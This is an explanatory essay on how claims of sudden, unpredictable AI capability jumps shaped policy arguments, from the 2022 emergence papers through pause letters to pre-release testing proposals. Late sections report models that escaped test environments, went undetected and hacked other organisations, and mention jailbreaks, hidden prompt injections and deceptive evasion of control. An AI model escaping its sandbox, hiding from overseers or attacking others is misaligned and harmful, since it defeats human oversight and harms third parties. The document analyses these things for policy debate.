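# How claims of unpredictable capability jumps have been used in AI policy arguments

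## The argument from sudden capability jumps

The argument from sudden capability jumps holds that governments should regulate artificial intelligence before its dangers are visible. A capability jump is a large gain in what AI models can do between one model and the next, or over a small increase in scale. The argument is based on a pattern that researchers described in 2022, in which some abilities stay absent as models grow over a long range of sizes, then appear within a single step up, at a point nobody had predicted. If useful abilities can appear this way, dangerous ones might too, and a government that waits for the first sign of danger may have no time to respond. Campaigners, policy researchers and lawmakers have all used some version of this argument.

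### Training, loss and scaling laws

Most of the evidence concerns language models, which are neural networks that take in text and predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. A network starts as a mathematical function whose parameters are random numbers. During training, a program feeds it text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody types in facts or rules of grammar. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers specify how a model learns and only afterwards discover what it has learned. Forecasting abilities is rarely an issue with ordinary software, because programmers write each function on purpose.

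Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For a text of n tokens it is

L = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually stood in position i. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one quarter the loss would be 1.39. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training, about 3 × 10²³ for the largest version of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

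A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to a model's size, data or training compute. Its basic form, as in the textbook treatment of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

Here C is the compute (or the size, or the amount of data), L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, a is a constant, and α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. For language models α is usually small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove only about 11% of the loss above the floor. This slow decline is remarkably steady. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one. However, the formula is only a curve fitted to data, and different kinds of model can follow different slopes.

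A developer can therefore predict a model's loss, with a stated error, before training it. The developer trains a few small models, fits a curve to their losses and reads off the loss of the large one. Predicting the large model's loss is not enough to predict what it will be able to do. Loss is an average over every kind of text, and three-digit sums make up a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from failing at sums to mastering them while the average barely changes. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day. The comparison is a good one, partly because meteorologists do forecast single days, with larger errors.

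Scoring is another reason for the mismatch. Most benchmarks count right answers and ignore the probability the model assigned to them. A model can assign a rising probability to the right answer without improving its score, as long as it still gives a wrong one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern on six tasks, where loss on the correct answers was already falling at model sizes that still scored close to chance. Other researchers later argued that the jumps are largely artefacts of scoring.

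### Two meanings of emergence

People writing about these jumps usually call them "emergence", a word with an older and rather different meaning. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a whole has properties its parts lack, which makes the whole hard to infer from the parts. For example, an ant colony behaves in ways no single ant does, and a lump of gold is shiny even though a gold atom is not.

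This older idea does not require suddenness. In *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) treats novelty as the defining feature and shows that it can come with or without a jump. When a liquid turns into a gas, its density changes abruptly, yet the two states do not differ in kind, because the right path through pressure and temperature leads from one to the other without an abrupt change. Glasses and some magnetic materials take on new behaviour through a smooth crossover as they cool. McKenzie also classes unpredictability as subjective, since it concerns the investigator's knowledge and not the system. This matters for policy because that knowledge can improve.

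In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to how AI researchers use the word "emergence". They say a system shows emergence when a new and simpler description of it becomes possible, as when engineers predict the flow of water without tracking molecules. By this definition, a sudden rise in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

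The newer meaning, abilities that appear suddenly as models scale up, has remained in use anyway. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it, and so does *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), though it also covers the dispute over scoring. The policy argument needs the newer meaning because in the older sense every ability of a neural network is emergent, as CSET notes, including those that improved slowly and visibly. Arguing from "emergence is everywhere in complex systems" to "dangerous abilities will appear without warning" therefore switches from the older meaning to the newer one.

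### The two papers of 2022

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI developer Anthropic, published their paper in February 2022 and addressed it to policymakers as well as engineers. They argued that large models have an awkward combination of predictable loss and unpredictable specific abilities. The predictable loss makes it safe to invest in a bigger model, but the investor does not know what abilities the money will produce.

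A well-known example of a sudden capability jump is three-digit addition by GPT-3. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. The figures come from OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Researchers showed each model some worked examples, then gave it 2,000 random problems and counted an answer only if every digit was right. Memorisation does not explain the result, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 problems.

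OpenAI had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so these figures don't show how steeply performance rose within that thirteenfold gap. The 13-billion-parameter model already solved about half of the two-digit sums, and someone watching those results might have guessed that larger models would solve longer sums.

Ganguli and colleagues gave two more examples. Gopher, a DeepMind model, scored under 30% on MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters, and 60% at 280 billion. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%. A family of Google models went from solving 6% of a set of programming problems to 13% when their size doubled, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The researchers had only an impression of how common such jumps are, which was that they occur on a minority of tasks but are "not especially rare".

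"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" describes an experiment in which an ability and a bias went unnoticed until someone tested for them. The researchers gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, a task no developer had built the models to do. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants 2.21 times as often as for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

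Ganguli and colleagues then made moderate policy proposals: public computing resources for academic researchers, better evaluation tools, more "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), research into abrupt jumps, and experiments with new forms of governance, including binding regulation. In September 2022 Anthropic condensed the paper into a two-page memo for policymakers, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. The memo's key sentence is blunter than most of the paper: developers "can't tell you precisely what new behaviors will emerge" as they scale up. Neither document included a call to stop training models, which an open letter made in 2023.

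Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, supplied the vocabulary for this argument in June 2022. They defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and wrote that such abilities therefore "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". They collected more than twenty cases from earlier work.

Unpredictability does not follow from the definition. An ability can be absent in a small model and present in a large one, yet rise between them along a predictable curve. The claim depends on an extra condition, visible in the paper's graphs, that scores stay near chance up to some threshold and then climb. CSET remarks that the formal definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although readers generally take both to be central. The word "simply" also limits the claim. Wei and colleagues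 showed that extending the line of past scores fails when the line is flat, not that every forecasting method fails, and they hoped further research would make prediction possible. In a summary for general readers, Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and co-author Rishi Bommasani kept the qualification but also wrote, more memorably, of abilities that "unpredictably surge".

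The strongest evidence offered for unpredictability is arguably that GPT-3's developers misjudged why it failed Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at full size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance.

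Other evidence in the paper counts against treating any threshold as fixed. Wei and colleagues place three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, where GPT-3's scores begin to rise from near zero, although it still got more than nine in ten additions wrong at that size. They also list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while two older models, both more than twice its size, did not. More recently, *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 98.5% to 100% on three-digit addition for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These sums involved no carrying, so the comparison with GPT-3 is loose, but the trend toward smaller models is clear enough. Better data and training methods let smaller models acquire an ability, so a rule tied to size or compute will eventually miss models that have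 it.

### The argument in numbered premises

Wei and colleagues wrote that risks could emerge as abilities do, and named inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the things future models might bring. Put together with the findings on scale, this gives an argument that policy writers have stated in many forms. In full it runs:

1. Some abilities arrive sharply: scores stay near zero over a wide range of scale and then rise steeply.
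2. Developers cannot forecast which abilities will do so, or when.
3. Dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous hacking, may arrive in the same way.
4. Safeguards take time to design, agree on and put into force.
5. So safeguards must be in force before anyone has seen the danger.

A rule adopted on this reasoning is precautionary, meaning that it takes effect before there is proof that the harm will occur. CSET warns that models may pose threats "without time for adequate mitigation measures". Whether there is enough time depends on the lead time, which is the delay between deciding on a safeguard and having it in force, and the warning time, which is the delay between the first reliable sign of a danger and its arrival. Waiting for the sign is safe when the warning time is longer than the lead time. Premises 1 to 3 are reasons to think that the warning time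 could be close to zero, and premise 4 is that the lead time is not close to zero.

Premise 3 is an argument by analogy. Ganguli and colleagues called their own examples "relatively anodyne", and adding numbers is very different from building a weapon. In favour of the analogy, training does not separate harmless skills from harmful ones, so there is no obvious reason why only the harmless ones should jump. Against it, serious harm usually takes many skills together, along with materials, access and persistence. That combination might well grow more gradually than any one test score, though it might also be harder to foresee. According to CSET, the way benchmark results translate into real-world effects may be even less predictable than the results themselves.

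The argument also assumes, without stating it as a premise, that early safeguards are worth the burden they impose. If the danger is improbable or the safeguard very burdensome, waiting may be better even if the danger would come without warning. Premise 2 also makes it harder to choose safeguards, because someone who cannot say which dangerous capability is coming will struggle to say which safeguard to prepare. An advocate of precaution can answer that some measures, such as testing, security against theft and the means to withdraw a model, are useful against most dangers. That is a reasonable answer, though it supports general measures much better than specific ones.

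### Sharp, not forecastable and undetected

"Sudden and unpredictable" runs together properties that can occur separately, and they call for different policies.

An ability can emerge abruptly and still be predictable. Solar eclipses are abrupt, and astronomers publish their dates decades ahead. If developers could predict, within a known margin, how much compute models would need to hack into networks unaided, the steepness of the rise would not matter much. Regulators could count back from the predicted date by the lead time to decide when to act. They could also rely on an if-then commitment, a promise or rule that a stated safeguard applies once somebody observes or forecasts a stated capability. But a sharp rise would prevent them from relying on early, weak versions of the ability as a warning. Developers who cannot forecast the rise would have to test at small steps in scale to avoid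 missing it, as OpenAI did with addition.

An ability can also be unpredictable and still grow slowly. Ganguli and colleagues found that the toxicity of model outputs, measured as rude or disrespectful language, rose smoothly with model size. Even if nobody could have predicted that rise, regular measurement would have shown it before it became severe, and a government could have set its trigger well below the level it feared. Unpredictability calls for precaution mainly when the rise is also sharp, because then neither prediction nor measurement gives warning. In that case, a rule has to be based on something known beforehand. The usual candidate is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

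An undetected ability is one that a finished model already has but its developer has not yet found. The surprise when it is found has nothing to do with scale. In the reoffending experiment, accuracy climbed with model size and the bias grew smoothly, so there was no sharp rise or failed forecast. The result was unexpected because no one had looked for it. A developer can also miss an ability because the technique that reveals it is not yet known. Asking a model to reason step by step can greatly improve its mathematics with no further training, so a test run before anyone knew this would have understated what the model could do. Thorough testing takes time. CSET notes that trials of whether GPT-4 could help people plan biological attacks took almost a year from the model's release to develop and carry out, and that a negative result does not prove that the ability is absent.

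The remedies for undetected abilities are therefore a wider search before release, continued testing and monitoring afterward, rewards for outsiders who find problems, and a way to restrict a model already in use. Better scaling laws would not help much. Halting the training of larger models would not help much by itself either, because the ability is in a model people already have.

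## Open letters and calls for a pause

The best-known call to pause the training of larger AI models is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, about a week earlier. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

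### Unpredictability in the 2023 letter

The letter mentions emergence after demanding a pause, in a sentence that limits the demand. The institute wanted to stop only "the dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", not AI development in general. This wording links the danger to model size, and without that link there would be little reason to halt larger models in particular.

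The letter's case for a pause depends more on a similar claim near its start, where the institute described AI systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". It then said that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that they need more confidence when the possible effects are greater. By that standard, a developer who cannot predict what the next model will do should not train it yet, because they cannot be confident that its effects will be good. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

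The letter contains no claim that abilities arrive sharply. Its argument doesn't need one, because under such a demanding standard unpredictability alone justifies a pause. But the standard is open to challenge. If abilities grow gradually, a developer can train a slightly larger model, measure it, and stop when something worrying begins to show. Anyone who rejects that approach has to believe either that abilities may rise too steeply to catch in time or that learning by small steps is itself too risky.

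The letter's sentence about emergent capabilities has no footnote. Its notes don't cite Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 paper had made "emergent abilities" a standard term, or Ganguli and colleagues. The longest note lists twelve works in support of the opening claim, that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. To support the claim that current systems were becoming human-competitive, the letter cites OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a Microsoft paper on early experiments with the model. Perhaps the writers thought unpredictability was too familiar to need a source, but without one, readers outside the field had no starting point for checking the claim.

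### Measuring "more powerful than GPT-4"

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, explained how the threshold for a pause might work. It said most researchers agreed that the total computation in a training run was "a good proxy for how powerful it is", so a pause could apply to runs above a certain amount. It did not specify that amount, and OpenAI had not published a compute figure for GPT-4. Two weeks later the institute printed an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 had taken about 7,000% more training compute than GPT-3. Since GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a threshold at GPT-4's level would be near 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

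If nobody can predict a model's abilities from the compute used to train it, it is not obvious why compute should determine which models to stop. The best answer is probably that compute tracks general performance, even though it does not reveal particular abilities. A threshold at GPT-4 would then mark the largest model anyone had tested, not the point where danger began. That is a reasonable basis for a six-month rule but a weaker one for a permanent rule, because better training methods keep moving abilities into smaller models. Legislators still wrote compute thresholds into law later.

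Some of the examples in the FAQ concern a different problem, the risks of models that already existed. The Future of Life Institute mentioned 2022 research showing that a model meant to design medicines could design novel biochemical weapons, and a test in which GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A pause on training larger models would not have prevented either case, though it might have given researchers time to look for similar cases.

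The institute assumed that AI could match the best humans at almost any task and would do so sooner than many expected, but added that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this". Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

### The companion paper

The Future of Life Institute did cite a source for the claim about emergence in *Policymaking in the Pause*, its recommendations to governments of 12 April 2023. In a passage on auditing, the institute wrote that general-purpose systems trained on massive datasets have "unexpected (and often unknown) emergent capabilities". The footnote cites a survey by Bowman (2023), a researcher at New York University and Anthropic. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* came out on 2 April, after the letter, and relied on 2022 research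 by Wei and colleagues and by Ganguli and colleagues. The campaign therefore drew on that research at second hand, after it had made its main demand.

Bowman illustrated the point of those papers by writing that a laboratory that trains a larger model is "buying a mystery box". The same survey also reports that on the 202 tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, some scores rose gradually with scale, some rose abruptly, and others stayed level, fell or fluctuated. Bowman said he was making no significant policy recommendations and encouraged readers to cite the original studies directly.

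Two of Bowman's examples fit the words "often unknown" better than any jump does. Researchers seem to have discovered that GPT-3 could learn practical tasks from a handful of examples only after OpenAI had trained it. The public had had access to it for several months before researchers discovered that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning. The Future of Life Institute attached a suitable remedy for such undetected abilities to its claim, calling for independent audits and certification before a system goes into use. It also wanted governments to require a full risk assessment before granting access to large amounts of computing power.

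The companion paper justifies the pause differently, as a way to give governments time to catch up. It argues that AI was advancing at a "breakneck pace" while "the levers of governance are generally slow and deliberate", so a pause would "hold the moving target still". This argument would work even if developers could forecast every new ability, as long as models improved faster than governments could respond, so it seems stronger than the letter's appeal to unpredictability. It also supports a pause of more than six months, since the institute acknowledged that governments might not complete its programme in that time.

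### The chemistry and Bengali stories

In late March 2023, while the institute was gathering signatures, Chris Murphy, a US senator from Connecticut, made a bolder version of the claim to a much larger audience. He tweeted that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry", that nobody had programmed it to, and that it had "decided to teach itself". The tweet ended with the warning "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

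AI researchers objected within hours. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, asked Murphy not to spread misinformation (Gizmodo, 2023). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that every sentence was incorrect, and explained why in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*. ChatGPT contains no agent that decides to learn anything. Its developers trained it to model a body of text that included a great deal of chemistry. Murphy answered that "teach itself" was shorthand, and accused the critics of trying to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology". The accusation was unfair to Mitchell, who favours requiring transparency and accountability from AI companies.

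"Every sentence is incorrect" may be slightly too harsh. Murphy was right that ChatGPT is unlike ordinary software, because no programmer wrote rules of chemistry into it. But the tweet treated the lack of a programmer as evidence that ChatGPT had a will of its own, and suggested that the knowledge had come from nowhere. It included no evidence that the ability had appeared suddenly, or that anyone had tried and failed to predict it. The tweet reached the same conclusion as the argument from capability jumps, "we aren't ready", but gave almost none of that argument's premises.

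CBS broadcast a similar story in April on the news programme *60 Minutes*. According to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, the narrator called "emergent properties" the most mysterious issue in AI and said some systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". The narrator said one Google program had adapted on its own to "the language of Bangladesh, which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after very little prompting in Bengali, "it can now translate all of Bengali".

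The program was PaLM, and Google had trained it on Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed to Google's paper, which put Bengali at 0.026% of the training data. PaLM's training set had 780 billion tokens, so that share is roughly 200 million tokens. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the phrase "all of Bengali" an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim" and asked how anyone had tested it.

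Google defended a narrower claim than the one CBS broadcast. A spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. It had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate between them or answer questions. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said the year before that PaLM had never seen matching sentences in Bengali and English. If so, the model had combined skills in a way its developers did not directly teach, which is interesting but quite different from learning an unknown language. CBS did not compare PaLM with smaller versions of the model, so the broadcast gave no evidence of a jump with scale. "Emergent" had come to mean "not taught on purpose", which describes most of a language model's abilities.

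Margaret Mitchell could correct the story because Google had published the make-up of PaLM's training data. OpenAI had published much less about GPT-4, so an outsider would have had a harder time checking a comparable claim about that model.

### The critics the letter cited

Bender, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had a further grievance because the institute had cited their work. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of ever-larger language models, lists them and Angelina McMillan-Major as its authors and is the first work cited in the letter's longest note. In a joint statement published at the end of March, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including systems to mark synthetic media, but said these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

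*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, a research institute Gebru founded, is mainly concerned with responsibility. It argues that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and makes the machine seem responsible for actions its builders should answer for. It calls for companies to disclose when text or images are synthetic, document their training data and model designs, and be accountable for what their products put out. Its summary describes the harms as "real and present" and says they follow from the acts of people and corporations.

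Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher whose work the institute cited, also objected. Dori-Hacohen had argued that present-day AI could already worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that both short-term and long-term risks deserve attention, and that citing people means only "we claim they're endorsing that sentence". This defence fails for "Stochastic Parrots", because the institute cited the paper for the sentence about "human-competitive intelligence", an expression its authors specifically rejected.

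Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the note also cited, stood by the letter. He told Reuters that it was sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating. This is the usual argument for precaution, and it does not depend on capabilities jumping unpredictably.

On policy the two camps were closer than their language suggests. In its companion paper, the Future of Life Institute recommended strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, who would pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. That meets much of the demand for accountability. Unpredictability need not excuse a developer either, because a company that sells a product knowing it cannot predict how the product will behave has taken a risk with other people's safety. The critics were still right about the rhetoric, because a public that hears of machines teaching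 themselves may well think of AI as something that happens to people. Goudarzi (2023) made this point in May, when AI researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, arguing that AI is not a tsunami and that people can put the brakes on if it causes such worry.

Nobody did so at the time. On the day of that statement, the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". By September, when it published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute had counted more than 30,000 signatures and turned to calling for regulation.

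### Arguments from expected superintelligence

One day after the 2023 letter, *Time* had published a different argument for stopping, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that if anyone built a "superhumanly smart AI" under conditions like the current ones, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by international agreements and, if necessary, airstrikes on data centres that broke the ban. As Melanie Mitchell quotes the proposal, governments would set a ceiling on training compute and lower it over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". A falling ceiling would account for efficiency gains that a fixed limit at GPT-4 would miss, but the controls would have to keep widening.

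The Future of Life Institute moved to a similar position in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably". Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of an early institute newsletter, among them Bengio, Russell, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

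The *Statement on Superintelligence* bases its call for a ban on the companies' own plans. Its preamble says that leading companies have "the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade" and lists feared results ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), adds that leading experts expect such systems in under ten years and warn that nobody knows how to control them. This nearly reverses the institute's 2023 argument, which presented the next model as dangerous because nobody could say what it would do. The institute now based its warning on a rough prediction that a future model would outperform everyone. Someone who thinks the jumps of 2022 were artefacts of scoring could therefore sign without contradiction, though someone who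 expects progress to stall would see little urgency.

Unpredictability is also a problem for enforcing the ban, because the statement defines its target by ability. An inspector can measure a training run's compute beforehand, but would have to forecast the model's abilities to tell whether the run will produce superintelligence. The definition itself varies. The preamble describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most", a lower bar that developers might reach years sooner.

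The signatories also disagree about what they signed. One, writing in Asia Times, called it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban", in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Russell described it in Hardin's press release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text supports both readings, since a ban that ends when a condition is met is also a safety requirement, and which reading fits better depends on whether anyone can meet the condition.

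### The appeals of 2026

In 2026, AI companies themselves began to call for a slowdown. Anthropic wrote in June that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, saw reason to believe that some models could do this within two years.

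On 28 July, employees of several companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that both companies endorsed it. The signatories wrote that leading companies thought the automation of AI research might be close. They said it was "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress", but that capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control them.

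Unpredictability is also part of the employees' argument, but they were unsure how fast more capable models would arrive, whereas Wei and colleagues asked which abilities a model has at a given scale. Even a perfect forecast of what each size of model can do would not remove the employees' doubt, because it would not show when each model will exist. For the same reason, their case does not weaken if the jumps reported in 2022 turn out to be artefacts.

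They also asked for much less than a pause. They wanted the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, writing that society might need "the option to buy time". Building the tools early makes sense under a wide range of forecasts, since it would let any later slowdown begin sooner and is far less disruptive than stopping. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the regulatory climate might explain it. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials reviewed its capabilities.

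News reports again went further than the text. The employees asked for the means to slow down, but CBS News headlined its report *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026). Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down the AI race* (2026) linked the appeal to "a major autonomous AI hacking scandal". The scandal was real and recent, but the employees' stated concern, as Willison summarised it, was competitive pressure combined with automated research.

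Nineteen members of the House of Representatives did cite the hacking in a letter to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, on 10 August 2026 (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They demanded immediate public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies but did not ask for a pause. The letter said that an OpenAI model, which was supposed to have no internet access during a test, had exploited an unknown security flaw, reportedly escaped, gone undetected for days and attacked another company. It also said that Anthropic's models had left their test environment and hacked other organisations in three separate incidents, which Anthropic had failed to notice for months. The members wrote that these events "may be the canary in the coal mine", and they also cited the threat to millions of jobs.

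The canary comparison works only if danger gives some warning, so it conflicts with the argument from sudden jumps. The members treated small harms as a sign of larger ones to come and wanted Congress to act in between. The incidents also show how warnings can come too late to be of much use. If a company needs months to discover that its model has attacked someone, the public may learn of the first warning with little time left to act. Even a gradual rise in capability can catch people off guard if they aren't watching it, which is a good reason to require monitoring and prompt reporting, whether or not anyone could have predicted the models' skill at hacking.

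Unlike the 2023 letter, the OpenAI incident prompted the company to pause parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in a personal essay that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". He was referring to AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

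Axios reported that the Treasury answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This objection applies whatever the reason for a pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which is plausible but doesn't apply to a prohibition of indefinite length. The employees' request for international tools addresses the objection more directly, because a government has less to fear from slowing down if it can verify that its rivals have slowed too. According to the employees' account in Fortune, the world still lacks those tools.

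## The case for testing and licensing models before release

Requiring developers to test a model before releasing it is a milder response to unpredictability than a pause. Developers could keep training larger models, but what they could release would depend on what testers found. The most detailed early design for such a rule appeared in July 2023, less than four months after the pause letter. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments oversee the most capable models from training onward. Its 24 authors, who did not necessarily endorse every claim in it, came from universities and policy institutes as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

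In "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The dangerous capabilities they gave as examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, hacking on an unprecedented scale, and evading human control through deception. As far as they could tell, no model then in use had such capabilities.

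The definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. A company that trains a model to find toxic compounds knows roughly what it is making, so more targeted laws can deal with that model. The new rules were for general models, whose developers may not know what they are making.

### The Unexpected Capabilities Problem

The proposal to test and license models before release starts from what Anderljung and colleagues called the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. They meant that a model's dangerous capabilities "can arise unpredictably and undetected", whether its developer is still building it or has already released it. The term covers both capabilities that people failed to predict and capabilities that they failed to detect, and the evidence for the problem also mixes the two.

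Some of the evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who described sudden gains on tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They noted that other researchers attributed these jumps to how the tasks were scored, and responded to them in an appendix.

More of the evidence concerns models that developers had already released. Customers can fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data. Besides the gains from step-by-step prompting, researchers had found that a calculator, a search engine and a few examples made a model perform much better. Other people had used one model to search for the prompts that worked best on another, or built programs that call a model many times. Failures also turned up late, as when a user discovered, years after OpenAI released GPT-3, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

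Anderljung and colleagues added that a foundation model might be good at so many tasks that nobody could test them all. This is hard to dispute, and it limits what their own proposal to test models before release can achieve. Gains after release limit it further, because a model that passes its tests in January may be able to do more by June without any change to the model itself.

### Deployment safety and proliferation

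Anderljung and colleagues named two more problems, both made worse by the first. The Deployment Safety Problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and attackers hide instructions in emails or web pages that the model reads. Preventing misuse is hard even when the developer knows what to guard against, and a developer who does not know that a model can plan a cyberattack has no particular reason to train it to refuse such requests.

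The Proliferation Problem is that models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, which means many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its weights, the numbers needed to run it, on several websites. A month later, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though it did not perform as well.

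Testing before release is most valuable for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a model it runs on its own servers, it can restrict access the same day. Once the weights are public, it can no longer do so, and people may not learn how important it was to keep the weights private until after they are published. This part of the argument requires only that some abilities go undetected, so it would hold even if every ability grew gradually.

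### Rules for models that could be dangerous

Much of the AI regulation that governments were considering in 2023 dealt with particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought this would miss the worst cases, because users whom no regulator has identified, including criminals, can do harm with a model's unknown abilities. They concluded that the rules should apply to the model itself, before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. Their definition therefore covers models that could have dangerous capabilities, and they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might have them.

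Under the proposed standards, a developer would test for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately afterward, and would also test how reliably the model does what people intend. Outside experts would check the work, with enough time and access to do it properly. The result would decide what happens next:

| What the assessment finds | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Severe harm is extremely unlikely | Releases the model without special restrictions |
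| No severe risk, but notable doubt | Limits who can obtain the weights and watches for new evidence, for perhaps 12 months |
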